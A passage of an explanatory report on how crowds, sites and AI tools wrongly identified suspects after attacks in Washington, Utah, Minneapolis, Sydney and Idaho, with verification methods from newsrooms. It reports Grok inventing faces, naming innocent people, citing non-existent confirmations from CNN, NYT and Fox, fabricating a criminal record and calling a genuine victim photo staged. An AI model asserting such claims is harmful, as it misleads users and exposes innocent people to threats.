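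On 4 December 2025 the FBI announced the arrest of Brian Cole Jr., a 30-year-old from Virginia. Investigators found him using purchases of bomb-making materials, phone-tower data and a number-plate reader, according to an affidavit described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). These records come from independent sources, so agreement among them is much stronger evidence than two opinions about the same walk. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, said that there had been no new tip or witness, and officials credited a fresh analysis of evidence they already held. Prosecutors say that Cole confessed in a recorded interview. His trial is due to begin in February 2027.

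The Blaze retracted its article on the day of the arrest but noted that its sources stood by their information. Kerkhoff sued for defamation on 21 April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze over suggestion she planted Jan. 6 pipe* (2026). The defendants are Blaze Media, the two reporters and a publication they have since started. Blaze Media had fired Baker earlier that month, but Law & Crime found that he kept posting after Kerkhoff sued.

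After the retraction, in the summer of 2026, Cole's lawyers asked the court for subpoenas concerning Kerkhoff in an attempt to blame her for the bombs. Prosecutors opposed the request on 28 August. They wrote that the FBI had found "zero evidence connecting Kerkhoff in any way" and had investigated her only because of The Blaze's story, according to Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026).

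If The Blaze had sent its suspicion to the FBI and published nothing, Kerkhoff would have had less to fear from strangers. She might still have faced the search, which took place before publication. The Sedition Hunters' rule has the same weakness, because a name sent privately to the police can still lead armed agents to the wrong house. The sender can reduce the danger by stating exactly what the evidence is and what else might explain it.

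### Why a 94% match is not a 94% chance of guilt

A similarity score is high when the measurements from two recordings are close, but it doesn't show how many other people would score just as high. To use the score as evidence, an investigator needs to know how often two recordings of the same person reach it, and how often recordings of two different people do.

Suppose that 80% of pairs of videos showing the same person score 94% or more, and that 4% of pairs showing different people do. A score that high is then 20 times as likely if the suspect is the bomber as if she is not, so it multiplies the odds that she is the bomber by 20. If those odds were 1 to 100,000 before the comparison, they are now 1 to 5,000. If 40% of pairs showing different people score that high, perhaps because the program measures little more than pace and step length, the odds only double. The starting odds matter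 as much here as they did for the clue that fitted 50 innocent adults in a city. The match is also weaker evidence if someone compared many people with the video and reported only the best match.

In 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a guide to gait analysis for courts. Scoffield (2022), the judge in a Belfast murder trial, quotes its summary in *The Queen v Raymond O'Neill*. The society found no evidence that a person's gait is unique, given what analysts can measure, no credible database of how common particular features are, and no published and verified error rates. The guide dealt with comparison by eye, but the society added that automated methods would need rigorous testing before courts could rely on them.

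In the Belfast case, a specialist presented gait evidence cautiously. The analyst, Nadia Asgeirsdottir, compared a figure on CCTV outside the victim's home with footage of the defendant. She concluded that gait gave "limited support", the lowest level of support on her scale, to the proposition that they were the same person. The defence argued that this was worth nothing, but Scoffield let the jury hear it as part of a circumstantial case. According to the British code of practice for gait analysts, gait alone cannot currently identify a person from an open population, meaning one in which the culprit could be anybody. The Belfast prosecution already had other evidence against the defendant, whereas The Blaze used gait to pick out a suspect in a case where the police had no suspect.

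The prosecution in Belfast also took some care to get an independent opinion. Ivan Birch, who had analyzed the same footage in 2015, advised a new analysis when methods improved but declined to do it himself because his first conclusion might influence his second. The Blaze's analyst, however, seems to have known the program's score when giving the higher estimate. If so, the 98% was an adjustment to the 94% and should not count as a second result.

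Asgeirsdottir told the court that nobody who wrote the Royal Society's guide had experience in gait analysis or had consulted anyone who worked in the field. She agreed that gait cannot identify an individual, but said that it can narrow a pool of suspects or suggest that someone is not the offender. Research gives this claim some support. The Debrief summarises a review of nine studies by researchers at the University of Seville, who found that trained observers did better than methods based on measuring joint angles, which performed inconsistently on footage from real scenes. With one standard checklist, repeatability (the consistency of an analyst's own results) was about 79%, and reproducibility (the agreement between analysts) was 73%. Both percentages measure consistency rather than accuracy, and they come from tests that used computer-generated figures under good conditions.

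Amateurs are likely to trust a gait match too much. *The identification of individuals by observational gait analysis* (2019), which compared experienced analysts with other people, suggests that lay witnesses are likely to be more confident than experts in such identifications. A percentage from a computer program probably adds to that confidence. The resemblance might have justified asking where Kerkhoff had been on the evening of 5 January 2021, and her video would have shown where she was.

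### Asking a chatbot where a photograph was taken

Most open-source work deals with places and objects before people. To geolocate a photograph, or work out where it was taken, investigators compare its buildings, signs and hills with maps and satellite pictures. This can take days, while a chatbot will suggest a place in seconds. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group based in the Netherlands, was among those who researched the Capitol rioters, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Bellingcat has tested chatbots at geolocation several times.

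In 2023 Bellingcat tried Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. Bing imitated the methods of a human researcher but could not locate pictures by itself, according to GIJN. Results from June 2025 were better. Bellingcat gave 20 models the same 25 travel photographs and compared their answers with those from Google Lens, which finds similar pictures online. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse, according to *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on the map blog The Map Room.

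The test used photographs that had never been published, so no model could find a copy with a caption, and the only prompt was "Where was this photo taken?" *Saturday OSINT Special!*, a summary for open-source investigators, reports that three ChatGPT models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, beat Google Lens, especially on city scenes. Only o4-mini correctly located a view in the foothills of the Swiss Jura. Rural scenes were generally harder to locate, and Gemini and Claude models often named only a continent.

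In a further round in August 2025, Bellingcat gave five of the hardest photographs to GPT-5 Pro, which then cost €200 a month. According to GIJN, the model located them no more accurately than o4-mini-high had. Another photograph in the set showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the earlier round, most models had recognised the country but missed the town, and many had chosen Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside resort, apparently because of the wheel. All these models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better.

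The Scheveningen answer is a more dangerous error than "Europe", which is partly an abstention and too vague to send anyone to the wrong address. A town is specific enough to act on, and a user can't tell from the answer's wording whether the model recognised the hotel or only associated a Ferris wheel with that resort.

Even so, a wrong town can be useful to someone who checks it. A researcher who looks up Scheveningen can compare the seafront with the photograph, see that the hotel does not fit, and try other resorts along the same coast. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat made a similar point in April 2025, comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which is faster but still leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

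An OSINT group can safely use a chatbot to list places to check or features of a picture to look up. Before relying on a location, the group should match several fixed features, such as a roofline and the spacing of windows, with imagery that did not come from the chatbot. A second person can repeat the comparison without knowing the chatbot's reasons. If nothing matches, the group should record the location as unknown.

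Checking whether a news picture is genuine, and when and where it was taken, requires searching for the original. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots these questions about ten pictures by photojournalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* points out that a fact-checker could answer them fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search to a photographer or agency they can contact.

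A correct location can also do harm. If a photograph shows a private person's house, locating it reveals an address, which strangers can use as readily as a name. A group still checking whether that person is connected to a crime has the same reason to keep the address private as the Sedition Hunters had to stop posting names.

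## Invented faces and wrong names: Utah 2025 and Minneapolis 2026

In 2021, someone sharpened a picture of a rioter with a deep learning program, which added nonexistent tape to his hat. By 2025, anyone on X could get a similar result by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a clearer version of a photograph. Many people did so after a shooting in Utah that September. After a shooting in Minneapolis in January 2026, users asked Grok to remove the mask from an image of a man.

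In both cases, people online also gave a wrong name for the gunman. At least one of those names started with a person, not an AI system, so the faces and the names need separate explanations.

### Sharpened photographs in Utah

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at an event at Utah Valley University in Orem. The next day the FBI published photographs of a "person of interest" and asked the public to identify him. According to *Fact check* (2025) by the German broadcaster DW, the FBI released six security-camera images before the arrest. Only one showed the man's face from the front, and in it he wore a cap and sunglasses.

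People asked AI tools to sharpen the blurry pictures. Grok's versions were clearer but showed a different man. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes how Grok replaced the American flag on his shirt with a white patch of random shapes and changed the outline of his sunglasses. When one user asked for better quality, the result looked like Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president at the time. CBS News found another version in which the man looked much older than the 22-year-old whom police later arrested. The problem was not limited to Grok, since DW's fact-checkers made a similar fake with ChatGPT as a demonstration.

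On 11 September the sheriff's office of Washington County, in southern Utah, posted one of Grok's pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The man in it wore a watch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but it refused to remove the post and told a commenter that deleting posts is "highly discouraged" for a government agency. Some other fakes carried FOX 13's watermark, which could easily have led viewers to think that a newsroom had checked them. The tool had presumably copied the watermark from a genuine picture.

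Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who heads a centre on police and AI, told the station that such pictures would bring the FBI false information. He also thought some people might not call if the person they had in mind didn't look like the popular fake. That second harm is hard to measure because nobody records the calls people decide not to make. The suspect lived in southern Utah, so the sheriff's followers may have included people who could have recognised him from the real photograph.

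Bueermann rejected a comparison with police sketches. A sketch contains information from a witness who saw the person, and viewers expect it to be rough because it looks like a drawing. Enhancing a photograph adds no information from a witness, and people take the result for a record of what the camera captured.

On 12 September Utah's governor announced that the man in custody was Tyler Robinson. Some users then compared his mugshot with an AI-generated face and saw two different people. One TikTok post listed differences in the mouth, chin and nose and suggested that the police had the wrong man. The differences were real because Grok had generated a different face, which the poster mistook for the FBI's photograph. Unlike most false leads, which implicate innocent people, this one made a suspect look innocent.

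### The retired banker in Toronto

Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was at home in Toronto when Kirk died. He had never heard of Kirk, according to The Independent. His daughter rang in a panic to tell him that people online were calling him the killer.

People started the accusation against Mallinson. After the shooting, officers led away a bald man named George Zinn in front of cameras. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) reports that Zinn was not the gunman and that police charged him with obstruction. Mallinson looks somewhat like Zinn. Mallinson's name seems to have come from an X account called Fox 11 Reno, according to *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), a reprinted New York Times report. The account had no connection with the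 Fox station in Nevada and apparently existed to draw readers to a website with advertisements. Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox" as the source. One post that named Mallinson received nearly 3 million views.

A few minutes of checking would have raised doubts. In *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, Schenk (2025) noticed that the man in police custody had a distinctive dimple in his chin, which Mallinson's photograph lacked. A LinkedIn profile with the same name and a similar picture placed Mallinson in Toronto.

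Users also asked Grok to check the story, and some of its replies repeated the accusation. One cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and described Mallinson as a registered Democrat from Utah. None of those outlets had named him, according to *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Retweets in Boston had made one claim look like many, but readers could trace the copies back. Grok's reply contained three invented confirmations, so a reader who trusted it would have thought that three newsrooms had separately checked the name. Other Grok replies called the connection unconfirmed or discredited, so the answer a user got depended partly on chance.

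CBS News counted ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before officials identified Robinson. Grok eventually posted a correction, but the wrong name and face were already circulating. The ten posts were few compared with the human posts about Mallinson and were probably a small part of what people saw. They may still have had a disproportionate influence, because some were replies to people trying to check whether the story was true. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan.

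A different accusation may have started with an AI system. Hunter Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting. On the evening of 11 September, Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, described Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. The claim had disappeared by the next morning. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misread web pages or missed context. Many pages about the shooting presumably mentioned both Kozak and the unknown gunman, and a summary could have merged the two even if no one had accused Kozak.

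Mallinson received messages calling him a "savage". He reported the matter to the police and tried to remove himself from social media, which he had used to help people with a rare and painful form of arthritis. He expected the attention to fade but worried that somebody might find the claim months later and start again.

### A masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Users on X uploaded frames from bystanders' videos and asked Grok to remove the officer's mask, and Grok filled in the lower part of his face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several of the resulting images. In one the officer is smiling, and in others his hands have moved. It is unclear who first posted the most popular versions.

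At least one post with an invented face passed a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). Gizmodo asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether one of the pictures was AI-generated, and Gemini answered that it was probably a real photograph. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in images made with Google's own tools, but this picture wasn't made with them. A user who checked the picture with Gemini could therefore have become more convinced that it was real.

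By the end of the day, people had given the face a name, Steve Grove. A Facebook post that Thompson (2026) examined for Lead Stories in *Fact Check* used that name with one of the invented faces and gave a telephone number so that readers could demand the man's prosecution. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that at least two men named Steve Grove had nothing to do with the shooting.

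One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota, and he told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. He woke on 8 January to accusations on his Facebook pages, and people threatened him and his family. Meta then removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes a post that proposed finding his address. Thousands more posts followed. Some people accused his newspaper of hiding the truth, and calls for a boycott continued after it denied any link with the officer.

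That newspaper was among the first to publish the right name, Jonathan Ross, on 8 January. Federal officials had said that the officer who shot Good had also been dragged by a car the previous June, and a court filing about that incident named him as Ross. Journalists could therefore identify him by matching the statement to the filing, without seeing the face under his mask.

### Where the name Steve Grove may have come from

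Grok invented the face, but it is unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the name. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, told the publisher that people had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned "Steve Grove". Gizmodo also thought that people were using face recognition on the fakes, but suggested a simpler possibility, that someone had picked up the name of a well-known man in Minneapolis. Neither NPR nor Thompson could establish which explanation was right.

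Tuquero found that the gun-shop owner in Missouri resembles the invented face. This favours a face search, because the resemblance would be a coincidence if the name had come from the publisher. Such a coincidence may be less unlikely than it seems, because once the name was circulating, users could look through everyone called Steve Grove and choose the one who fitted best, as volunteers had done with the retired firefighter from Chicago. There were also several versions of the face, so he had more chances to resemble one of them.

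If DiResta is right, the case involved two machine errors in sequence. A face search on a real photograph of the culprit may return him among the results. If an image model has drawn half of the face, the search still returns the closest match it can find, who is probably someone with no connection to the case. His resemblance to the picture then seems to confirm that the picture is accurate, even though the search returned him because of that resemblance.

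Even if a person supplied the name, the invented face still did some harm. It gave the accusers what looked like a photograph of Steve Grove in uniform, which probably persuaded more people than a name alone would have.

### Why a blurred face cannot be restored

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each of which records how bright one small area is. When a face is far from the camera, a single pixel covers a patch of skin and records only its average brightness. Take a patch that a better camera would have recorded as four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 10 for white. Suppose the poor camera records one pixel with a brightness of 6. Any of these originals could have produced it:

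| Top two pixels | Bottom two pixels | What the patch might show | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 8, 0 | Pale skin with a dark mole | 6 |
| 6, 6 | 6, 6 | Smooth, slightly darker skin | 6 |
| 9, 9 | 3, 3 | The edge of a shadow | 6 |

If brightness takes only whole numbers, 745 different patches average exactly 6. They all produce the same recorded pixel, so no program can work out from that pixel which patch was there. A picture made of 100 such pixels would have 745^100 possible originals, a number with 288 digits.

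Almost all of those originals would look like static. An image model can rule them out because it has learned from its training photographs which patterns occur in faces. Many different faces remain, all of which would shrink to the same blurred picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a face given the picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the face, multiplied by how common such faces are. The first factor is the same for every face that fits perfectly, so the choice depends on how common such faces are, which the model estimates from its training data.

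Plain skin is more common than a mole, so the model usually draws plain skin. This helps explain the waxy, smooth faces in Utah. It also makes the man much harder to recognise, because people use scars, moles and similar marks to tell faces apart.

The chatbots, including Grok, also redrew parts of the scene that were already visible, although a careful enhancement should at least agree with what the camera recorded. One of the Utah fakes had black shoelaces where the FBI's photograph seems to show white ones. An investigator can test for this by shrinking the enhanced picture to the size of the original and comparing the two. A clear difference proves that the enhancement is wrong, but even if the two agree, the new face is only one of many that would fit the original.

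A photo of a masked face gives a model even less to work with, because the camera recorded cloth instead of the mouth and chin. The eyes and forehead may suggest a rough age, but the model generates everything below them from its training data. Different requests about the same officer therefore produced different faces, much as Kalai's chatbot gave three dates for one birthday.

### Experiments on enhanced faces

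Enhancement cannot recover lost detail, but it might still make a face easier to recognise. Sharper edges could help a viewer notice what the blurred picture does contain. Researchers have tested this with people and with software, and the results are mixed.

Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022), in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, tested how well people recognise faces in enlarged photographs. They shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to as little as 20 by 20 pixels, then enlarged them with either an AI model or a standard method that only blends neighbouring pixels. Each of 135 volunteers tried to name the faces, half of them enlarged by the AI model and half by the standard method. The researchers excluded nine volunteers whose answers were mostly blank or jokes.

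The AI versions looked much better, but on average people recognised them no more often. The effect varied widely between faces. AI enhancement raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 percentage points and lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton by 25, apparently because it made her look younger and added other flaws. Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, a forensic video company.

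This experiment resembles a police appeal fairly closely, since the FBI hoped that somebody who already knew the man would recognise him. A neighbour who sees an enhanced picture may happen to recognise the person, as with Willis, or may fail to recognise someone they know. Neither the neighbour nor the police can tell in advance which will happen.

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) tested facial recognition software on digital line-ups. Each line-up contained one picture of the same person as a given photograph and five pictures of people who closely resembled that person. A program passed if it ranked the correct person as the most similar. Of two widely used programs, ArcFace passed 89.7% of the time and FaceNet 76.9%. Norman and Farid then used a generative model to turn the line-up faces towards the camera and fill in covered parts,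 which is close to what users asked Grok to do in Minneapolis. The pass rates fell to 80.4% for ArcFace and 58.7% for FaceNet. The altered faces looked better to people but had apparently lost some of the features that distinguish one person from another.

Adding a second tool, which restores fine facial detail, corrected some line-ups that had failed but caused 60% of those that had succeeded to fail. It could therefore be useful if applied only to the pictures that needed it. The researchers could identify those pictures because they knew the right answers, which a detective would not. The researchers are developing a program to predict which pictures will fail without help. *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (Norman and Farid, 2024), their earlier study of sharpening and similar methods, found that these also failed to improve recognition when applied to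 every picture.

More recent results are somewhat better. In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used footage from a real security camera. Without enhancement, their software identified the right person 62.6% of the time. With four ready-made enhancement models, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 64.8%. Further training on photographs that the researchers had blurred raised the best model to 70.1%, although the training photographs seem to have included people from the test. Training on real footage instead left one model at 62.8% and reduced another to 3.2%.

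Even at 70.1% accuracy, about three names in ten were wrong. The right person was always in the test collection, and the software always returned the nearest match. In a real investigation, the culprit may not be in the collection, and software that always returns a match will then name the wrong person.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of enhancement. It reports that enhancement raised accuracy on degraded pictures by 55.4 percentage points and calls it critical for practical forensic use. Das and colleagues gained only about two points with ready-made models. The difference may depend on the kind of damage, because a model can learn to undo a regular blur more easily than the mixture of movement, shadow and odd angles in real footage. A gain of 55.4 points is a good reason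 to keep testing these tools, but it does not make the added details genuine. A detective who searches with an enhanced face should also search with the original and distrust a name that appears only after enhancement.

A safer way to improve a poor picture is to use more pictures. Suppose the person moves slightly and a second frame shows that the top two pixels in the earlier patch average 8. Only 45 of the 745 possible originals fit both measurements, and they include the patch with the mole but not the plain skin or the shadow. The second frame adds information about this particular face, which a model trained on faces in general cannot do.

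Experiments support this approach. In *Enhancing CCTV*, Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) averaged several pixelated images of the same person. Both people and computer programs matched the averages more easily than single pixelated images. When the team published the finished study, the University of York (2018) added that one of the programs was a commercial system widely used in forensics. Newer methods combine the two ideas. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generative model that uses several low-quality frames of a person to distort their identity less, and reports considerably better recognition.

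More frames would have helped the public less in Utah, because most of the published images showed the man from behind or from the side. In Minneapolis, more frames could not have shown the officer's mouth and chin unless a camera had filmed him without the mask.

### What the companies changed

Perplexity, an AI search company whose bot on X had called the Kirk shooting a "hypothetical scenario", removed the bot from the platform. xAI changed Grok's image tools in January 2026, but it did so because people had been using them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 9 January, two days after Good's death, xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked all users on X, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, according to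 Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). DW reports that xAI also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

The subscription rule may have reduced unmasking requests, since fewer people could make them. The other measures addressed clothing but not masks or blurred faces. A developer's written rules could let a model enlarge or brighten a photograph but forbid it to draw the hidden part of a real person's face. It is unclear whether xAI has adopted such a rule for Grok.

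## The Bondi Beach attack of 2025 and how newsrooms check names

On Sunday 14 December 2025, the day after the shooting at Brown University, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They killed 15 people and wounded 42. A bystander ran up behind one of the gunmen and pulled the gun from his hands. About an hour later, a video of this was circulating on X.

The bystander was Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old fruit shop owner who had moved to Australia from Syria in 2006. Grok gave some people who asked about him the wrong name or a false description of the video. Journalists were working on the same questions that night, so each error can be matched to the newsroom checks that would have caught it.

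### Grok's answers about the attack

Grok described the video of Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park, perhaps to trim it. According to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a collection of fact-checks by European public broadcasters, the reply added that a branch had damaged a parked car and that searches showed "no verified location, date, or injuries". The video does include a tree, where Ahmed put the gun down, so Grok may have based its answer on something in the footage. The remark about searches probably made the answer more convincing by suggesting that Grok had searched for evidence of an attack and found none.

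Grok also mistook a picture of Ahmed for one of an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days, and cited CNN among its sources. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, adds that Grok attributed another scene from the attack to Cyclone Alfred, a storm earlier that year. Grok corrected this only after a user who doubted the answer pressed it to look again. xAI responded to AFP's request for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

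Another error hurt Arsen Ostrovsky, who survived the attack with a head wound. A photograph of his bloodied face spread on X within hours. Some users called him a "crisis actor", a conspiracy theorists' term for someone who pretends to be a victim, and shared a reply in which Grok labelled the genuine photograph as staged or fake. Someone also used Google's image model Nano Banana Pro to make a picture of red paint being put on his face. In July 2026, a Google manager told a government inquiry that a YouTube video mocking Ostrovsky's wound met the company's standards and would stay online (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google defends ‘crisis actor’ video in Australia*).

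### Where Edward Crabtree came from

When users asked who had disarmed the gunman, Grok sometimes named Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional. The name appears to have come from a website called The Daily, whose address imitated that of The Daily Aus, an Australian news outlet. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, found that somebody had registered the address anonymously on the day of the attack. The pictures beside the article and the photograph of its supposed author, a crime reporter called Rebecca Chen, changed at random whenever the page reloaded. A Belgian journalist who examined the site suspected that its creators had used AI. If so, an AI system may have invented Crabtree before Grok repeated the name.

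The article described Crabtree's usual weekend walk and claimed to have interviewed him in hospital. AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* reports that it also contained a made-up quotation from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and said the attack happened at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday. Police say it began at 6:40 p.m. on Sunday. A local reader would have noticed the wrong day at once, but the error evidently did not stop Grok from relying on the article.

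The name then spread through circular sourcing. A user might have seen it in a post, asked Grok whether it was right, and opened the article Grok had relied on. That user would have seen the name three times and might have felt fairly sure of it, although all three mentions came from one website. The article also falsely attributed its claims to witnesses and the authorities.

As people copied the name, they attached true facts about Ahmed to it. A post on X with more than 80,000 views called Crabtree a father of two and a local fruit shop owner, according to DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025). Anyone who compared the post with a real news report would have found that the age, family and occupation matched, and might have concluded that the report had the name wrong. Some users wanted to believe this, and according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played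 out on X's Community Notes*, many of them disputed that a Muslim immigrant had stopped the gunman and falsely claimed that Ahmed was a Christian or a native Australian.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1307* lists Grok as having "generated and repeated" a false identity, but the evidence about the website suggests that Grok only repeated it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model can abstain when it has no source for a name, but once it finds one it must assess whether the source is reliable. Requiring chatbots to always cite a web page would not have stopped the Crabtree story, because there was a web page to cite.

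### The other Naveed Akram

Police said the gunmen were a father, who died at the scene, and his 24-year-old son, who was in hospital. Before police named either man, the Australian public broadcaster ABC, citing an anonymous official, identified one of them as Naveed Akram, from the western Sydney suburb of Bonnyrigg. The name was correct, but people who searched for it on Facebook found another Naveed Akram, a 30-year-old who runs a car rental business and lives in a different part of the city. They copied a photograph of him smiling in a green Pakistan cricket shirt, and some posts that called him the gunman were shared thousands of times.

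He learned of this at about 9:30 p.m. on Sunday, less than three hours after the attack began. He told AFP that he had received death threats and did not dare to go outside (Arab News, *‘Terrified’ Sydney man misidentified as Bondi shooter turns to Pakistan consulate*, 2025). His relatives in Pakistan also received phone calls. He posted a video that night saying that he and the suspect shared only a name, and the Pakistani consulate published a video appeal on Monday.

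The accusers seem to have needed only a search box, not AI. Because they had searched by name, every profile they found would share the suspect's name, so the match was weaker evidence than it probably looked. If five people in Sydney shared the name and nothing else distinguished them, a searcher who picked one profile would have a 20% chance of choosing the right man, or no chance if the suspect had no profile. The suspect's age and suburb could have distinguished the two men. So could the news that the surviving gunman was critically injured, since he would have been unable to post videos from home.

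Wise, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters*, found that pictures of another supposed gunman, "Khaled al-Nablusi", were photographs of a writer with a beard added. After a shooting at a US Army base in August, posts had used pictures of the same man under another name. A third suspect, "David Cohen", existed only in an apparently AI-generated screenshot of a Facebook profile, in which the "Add friend" button read "Ernsage".

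### A correct name with a false record

On 29 June 2025, a gunman in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, shot and killed two firefighters and injured a third. Authorities named the suspect as Wess Roley, 20, whom they had found dead at the scene. The next day an X user posted screenshots of Grok's account of Roley's past. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) checked that account claim by claim. Grok had written that police arrested Roley in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, that prosecutors charged him with a felony, and that he pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. It had also written that he threatened his family and that a court ordered him to stay away from them. One post repeating the claims received 1.8 million views.

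The sheriff's office ran a national check and found no criminal record. Local officers had dealt with Roley five times over minor matters, either trespassing or welfare checks, and no relative had requested the checks. Court officials and prosecutors in the Arizona county where he had lived found no cases either. He might have had a sealed juvenile record, but that could not explain an adult arrest in 2024, when he was 18 or 19.

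The court order in Grok's answer may have been a distorted version of a real one. Divorce records from 2015 show that a court ordered Roley's father to stay away from Roley and his mother, and Grok could have reversed the roles. But the newspaper report of those records came out a day after Grok's answer, so Grok may also have invented the order.

Checking Roley's name would have revealed none of this, because the name was correct and, if anything, made the rest more believable. A verification protocol therefore has to cover each detail separately. Some news organisations already do this with footage. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study of how newsrooms use pictures taken by the public, describes how Storyful, a verification company, labels each video's source, date and location separately. An editor who did the same with Grok's biography of Roley would have marked his name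 as confirmed and his arrest, plea and court order as unconfirmed.

Roley was dead, so the false record could not prejudice a trial, but it could still hurt other people. It implied that his family had known he was dangerous and that the courts had let him go. Investigators looking for a motive might also have wasted time on an attack that never happened.

### Checking a name and a video, step by step

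Several large news organisations publish their methods for checking material from the public. A BBC video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*, reduces the work to establishing where and when a video was filmed and why it was posted. The agencies' guides don't state how long each step takes, which varies greatly, but most of the checks that mattered at Bondi were quick.

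A journalist usually begins by looking for the earliest copy of a claim. AFP's *How we work* suggests pasting a paragraph of text into a search engine to see where else it has appeared. In the Crabtree case, this would have led to one website, and a public register would have shown that its address was less than a day old. Both searches take a few minutes. A new address can expose a fake, but a more patient hoaxer could have bought an old one, so an old address doesn't prove that a site is genuine.

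Newsrooms can check a picture with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies. AFP helped develop a browser extension that cuts a video into stills and searches for each one. If the video of Ahmed had been the old viral clip that Grok described, this search would probably have found copies from before Sunday. Finding no earlier copies does not prove that a video is new, because search engines miss pictures that nobody has published before and can miss flipped images.

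For Akram, the reverse search led to a Facebook post from November 2019, which showed that the photograph was genuine and that the man in it was called Naveed Akram. DW found that he and the suspect looked clearly different, but a hurried editor could have taken the genuine photograph and matching name as confirmation.

The journalist then compares the picture with the place. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* gives an example from the earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan, on 1 January 2024. Reuters staff spoke to the person who had filmed a mudslide and obtained the original file, which contained the coordinates. They matched the buildings, fences and hills with Google Street View, then found the mudslide on a satellite image taken the next day. They did not rely on the coordinates alone because people can alter them.

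This step would have been easy at Bondi, since thousands of photographs show the beach and the footbridge from which the gunmen fired. It would have disproved the palm-tree story within minutes. DW used the same method on a TikTok video, viewed more than 270,000 times, that supposedly showed the gunmen walking along the beach before the attack. The video was AI-generated, with a cliff that was too smooth and large trees where Bondi has none.

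Shadows can establish the time of day. In Sydney in mid-December, a person standing on flat ground casts a shadow about half their height at 2:47 p.m., the time in the fake article, and about four times their height at 6:45 p.m. Time zones also need checking, because Google Trends displays the viewer's local time. Searches for Naveed Akram's name began to rise at about 8 p.m. in Sydney, after the attack, which a user in New York would have seen as 4 a.m. on the same Sunday. Some users claimed that the searches had risen before the attack, as if somebody had known about it in advance.

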